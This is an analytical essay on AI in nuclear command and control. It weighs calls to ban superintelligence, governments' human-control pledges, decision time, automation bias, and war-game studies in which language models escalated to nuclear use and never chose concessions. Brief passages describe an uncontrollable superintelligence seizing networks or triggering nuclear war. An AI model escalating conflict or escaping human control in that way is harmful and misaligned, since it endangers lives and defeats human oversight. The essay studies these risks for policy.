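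The comparison works as an argument about the burden of proof, but it is weaker as evidence of how likely a disaster is, because the absence of a reassuring calculation does not show that the risk is high. Browne relies here on the judgement of experts, who disagree. Three days after his January question, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who works on AI, told the Lords that Hinton was among those who think superintelligence is close, and that the computer scientist Yann LeCun was among a minority who think it is a long way off (Hansard, 2026). Browne's case does not depend on a date, because if superintelligence would be impossible to control, a later arrival would give governments more time to agree on a prohibition but would not make one unnecessary.

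He wants the UK to act first by prohibiting the development of superintelligence domestically, and then to build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. He thinks the UK is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and was the first country to set up an AI safety institute. He does not think the institute is enough, because it evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis and could not protect the UK from a superintelligent system built elsewhere.

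In the article, Browne uses nuclear history to gauge the danger of superintelligence. He makes no argument about AI inside NC3, such as software that assesses missile warnings. The two concerns call for different remedies. A model that misreads a flash of heat can do harm without being intelligent, having goals or resisting anyone, because people may believe its mistake. A government can reduce that risk by testing the model, restricting its use or removing it. On Browne's account, superintelligence would be dangerous because it would be extremely capable and nobody could stop it. A worldwide ban on developing it would not affect the machine learning in today's warning systems, and companies could still try to build superintelligence if AI were banned from NC3.

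Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in the same January debate that superintelligent AI might trigger an accidental or intentional nuclear war, or use superhuman hacking skills to seize communications networks. A fail-safe review might catch some of the weaknesses that such an AI would exploit, so the two issues overlap, but Browne does not make this connection in the article. He also does not draw a lesson from his own account of near misses. If human override sometimes prevented disaster, as Reid had told the Lords in 2023, those near misses are a reason to protect human judgement within NC3 as well as to fear machines outside human control.

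### Whether a prohibition could work

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, had called the January debate to press for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Browne did not speak. Several peers backed the idea, including Lord Clement-Jones, who had served with Browne on the weapons committee. Tarassenko opposed it, having concluded after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether the law should compel companies to open their models to safety testing.

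Tarassenko did not explain why enforcement would fail, but Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, thought superintelligent AI would need far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and large installations that other states can observe, and North Korea acquired them anyway. If the first to build superintelligent AI would dominate everyone else, a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

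He probably overstated how easy it would be to hide development, at least for now, since the leading developers rely on enormous data centres. A terrorist group could not build one secretly, but a large state could, and it could also use an existing data centre for forbidden work with no change visible from outside. Markham's point about acting alone applies directly to Browne's plan, in which the UK would prohibit development at home before securing anyone else's agreement.

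In his RUSI article, Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, that would strip every state of its sovereignty and that could extinguish humanity. In principle, all governments should therefore be able to agree on a prohibition, and this shared interest may be the surest foundation for cooperation at a time of geopolitical upheaval. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that rivals would never want a ban. Hunt told the Lords that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries did the same, which suggests that even some of those competing to develop AI would prefer to slow down together.

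But Hassabis's condition is hard to meet. A government that wants nobody to build superintelligence may still fear that a rival is building it in secret, or believe that its own scientists could control it even if others could not. Browne does not explain how members of his coalition would check on one another, or what they would do about a state that did not join. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can agree in dangerous times. That treaty, however, requires declarations and inspections, so it supports a ban that states can verify more than one that rests on common interest alone.

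The vote on AI in NC3 is a more recent reason for caution, because governments that broadly agreed on the aim could not agree on a text. Every nuclear-armed state would suffer from an accidental nuclear war, and several have publicly endorsed human control. Yet none of the nine voted for the resolution of December 2025, even though it was not legally binding. According to RSIS, Russia thought the General Assembly was the wrong place to begin, and Pakistan thought the text took too little account of differences between nuclear-armed states.

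## Whether human control of the launch decision is enough

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In February 2026, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group warned about the software that helps produce alerts and the advice that follows them, which most of these promises do not address. Ernest Moniz, who convenes the group with Browne, had pointed out a year earlier that a leader in the loop can still be misled.

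### What governments have promised

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes most of the relevant texts in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates. The texts differ in how much of the chain from sensor to launch order they cover.

| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
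| UK, France and US, working paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered by the word "informing", but with no mention of AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Covered | Not covered by the principle of human action |
| Russia, report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Covered in general terms | Unclear |
| US, report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Covered | Covered by the word "informing" |
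| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as described by a US official | Covered by implication | Unclear |

In the 2022 paper, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, and they repeated this formula at the UN in October 2025. Shanahan adds that an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained this language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The formula is also loose, because an officer who reads out a machine's summary to a president is involved in informing the decision, even if the officer cannot check the summary.

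Biden and Xi affirmed only "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The US defence act that Congress passed the following month says that AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Both conditions could be met even if a president ordered a launch because of a false warning.

The most recent understanding is the hardest to assess. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists no pledge on human control. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had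 agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch is plainly a major military action, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

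In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Even a well-defined rule about the launch decision would not solve the problems of haste, misplaced trust and escalation.

### How many minutes a leader has

James Johnson told the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a Russian intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine as little as 15. These figures give a rough upper limit on the time available for a decision, since the other steps in the chain must fit within the same period.

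Johnson did not say how long those steps take, so the times here are assumed for illustration. If detection and assessment took five minutes, the briefing two, and authenticating, transmitting and carrying out the order another five, the steps would take 12 minutes in all. The leader would then have 18 minutes to decide about the intercontinental missile and three to decide about the submarine-launched one.

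Suppose that software cuts detection and assessment from five minutes to two. The time left for a decision would double in a submarine attack, from three minutes to six, but grow by only a sixth in the other case, from 18 minutes to 21. The argument for faster analysis is therefore strongest when time is shortest. If the other steps took 15 minutes instead of 12, a leader facing a submarine attack would have no time to decide without the software.

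But the leader gains those minutes only if the procedures reserve them for the decision. Armed forces could instead use them to prepare a faster response, or officers could come to expect a quicker answer. According to Shanahan, General Cotton told the US Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", which is a different aim from giving a leader more time to decide.

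Rivals may also react, because a state that fears an opponent can quickly find and destroy its weapons has a reason to use them early. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes how AI that reliably tracked mobile launchers and missile submarines could create this fear, especially if the opponent had also automated parts of its decision-making. Even the belief that it had done so could be destabilising. He concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured the effect.

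The calculation matters only to a leader who may want to launch before the incoming missiles land. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other situations. The US and Russia have land-based missiles that an attack could destroy, so their leaders could face this deadline. The UK keeps a submarine hidden at sea that can retaliate after an attack, so a prime minister could in principle wait for proof. Decision time is therefore a weaker argument for restraint in the UK than in the US or Russia. Bad information would be dangerous in all three countries. Christopher King told the Lords committee that even under human control, leaders needed accurate information and as much time as possible.

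### Trusting the machine

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the US had launched an intercontinental missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the US would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

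Petrov later said that he had been far from certain the alarm was false. No one can show that he alone prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted it. But he had no authority to launch, and he made his judgement several steps before any launch decision, so a pledge of human control that covers only the final order would not have protected that judgement.

A modern officer might have less reason for doubt. Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with the absence of radar evidence, whereas software that merged both into a single score could hide the disagreement. He also knew that his system was unproven. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Officers might therefore be less likely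 to question a better warning system when it failed.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had already tested automation bias in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, the UK, China and Russia. The participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This showed who followed bad advice and who refused good advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least knowledge leaned slightly towards distrusting the algorithm, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

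In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it.

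The result is mildly encouraging for nuclear command, because it suggests that automation bias is not fixed. But the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They were not tired or frightened, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Officers can learn how reliable targeting software is by using it repeatedly, but no officer has ever seen a warning system detect a real nuclear attack. The president or prime minister who decides whether to launch may have had no comparable training.

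Distrust of machines can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling officers to be more sceptical of machines is therefore a poor remedy by itself. They also need independent evidence and enough practice to know when the software is likely to be wrong.

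### Escalation between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a war game that provides recent evidence on escalation. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had only language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

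At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down, and the other side reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

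GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This gives some support to the argument about decision time, but the deadlines were set in turns, not minutes, and were part of particular crisis scenarios. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

The game is weak evidence about real nuclear systems. Its rules rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The states and their leaders were fictional, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. The models also made the final decisions, a power no government proposes to give them. In a real crisis, a model would be more likely to summarise intelligence for people who could reject its advice. Payne says that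 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence, and newer models have replaced the three he tested.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI found more restraint with a different method. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend what a named state should do. They asked every model each version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

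These percentages do not directly contradict Payne's, because he counted every game in which a weapon was used at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. But both studies tested GPT-5.2, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. The wording does too, since in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

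Inconsistency may be the more useful finding for a nuclear adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear course in others. A leader who saw only one of these recommendations would not know that the same software might have given different advice if asked again. But the benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a group of officers would be more consistent.

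Neither study tests inadvertent escalation between governments. It could plausibly arise through systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In his speech to the laureates, Kimball warns that a state might interpret a cyberattack on its conventional command network as an attack on its nuclear forces if the two were connected. A human would still decide how to respond, but would be responding to a threat the attacker had not intended.

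### The case for using AI

AI could make mistaken nuclear use less likely by improving the warning itself. Shanahan, who is otherwise cautious, accepts that it might improve early warning and detect and track an adversary's systems more consistently. A model trained on reflected sunlight might have recognised the cause of the 1983 alarm and not alerted Petrov. If such a tool were kept out of early warning, people would go on making errors that it could have caught.

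More accurate software would still make some errors. Suppose a system examines 10,000 suspicious flashes a year, none of them from an attack. Software that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms, and software ten times as accurate would produce one. That is an improvement, but officers who have not seen a false alarm for months may be more inclined to believe the one that remains. Shanahan himself is concerned that AI may give leaders false confidence in their picture of events.

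The software can bring both benefits and danger, and the balance depends on how a state uses it. A model that prompts analysts to look again at the raw data is safer than one whose score goes straight to the leader. Kimball would physically disconnect warning software from launch systems and keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. These measures would help a leader's judgement more than another promise that a human will give the order, and they would complement the fail-safe reviews that Browne and his colleagues want.

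A legal ban raises separate objections. Johnson told the Lords committee about a bill in the US Congress that would deny funding for any automated nuclear launch without meaningful human control. Its opponents argued that the bill reflected an exaggerated fear of intelligent machines and would weaken deterrence by obstructing efforts to process data faster. They also thought it would leave the president less time to respond. A stronger version of the deterrence argument comes from experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne summarises. They found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems might be more credible because humans have less control over them.

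As Johnson described it, the bill concerned the launch and not the analysis of data, so the objections about speed are weak against it. They are stronger against the Lords committee's proposal to ban AI throughout NC3, which could exclude software that gives a leader extra minutes. An automated threat that an enemy believes because nobody can stop it also cannot be stopped after a false alarm, which undermines the credibility argument.

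Johnson was persuaded by the remaining objection, that if the US ruled out AI while Russia and China were adopting it, it would give up something it could trade for their restraint. But the US committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop, and China still joined it in affirming human control two years later, so self-restraint on the launch decision evidently did not make agreement impossible. The objection is stronger for warning and advice, where the US would give up something more useful and China has promised less.

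Verification would be difficult in either case. Johnson pointed out that inspectors can monitor nuclear material because it is physical, while AI is mostly software and changes constantly. King agreed that states might be unable to verify or enforce an agreement on AI in NC3, but thought even a political commitment would help reduce risk and build confidence if every nuclear-armed state joined, especially if it also prohibited interference with command systems.

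Finally, a sceptic could say that people remain the more likely cause of nuclear war. A leader may start one deliberately, out of anger or after misjudging an opponent, without software being involved. No one can quantify either danger from the evidence, but it would be reasonable to think the human one is larger today. Kimball makes a similar observation about the few people with sole authority to order a launch, and treats it as a reason not to add machine errors to human ones. He also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to discover a mistake made by a person or a machine.
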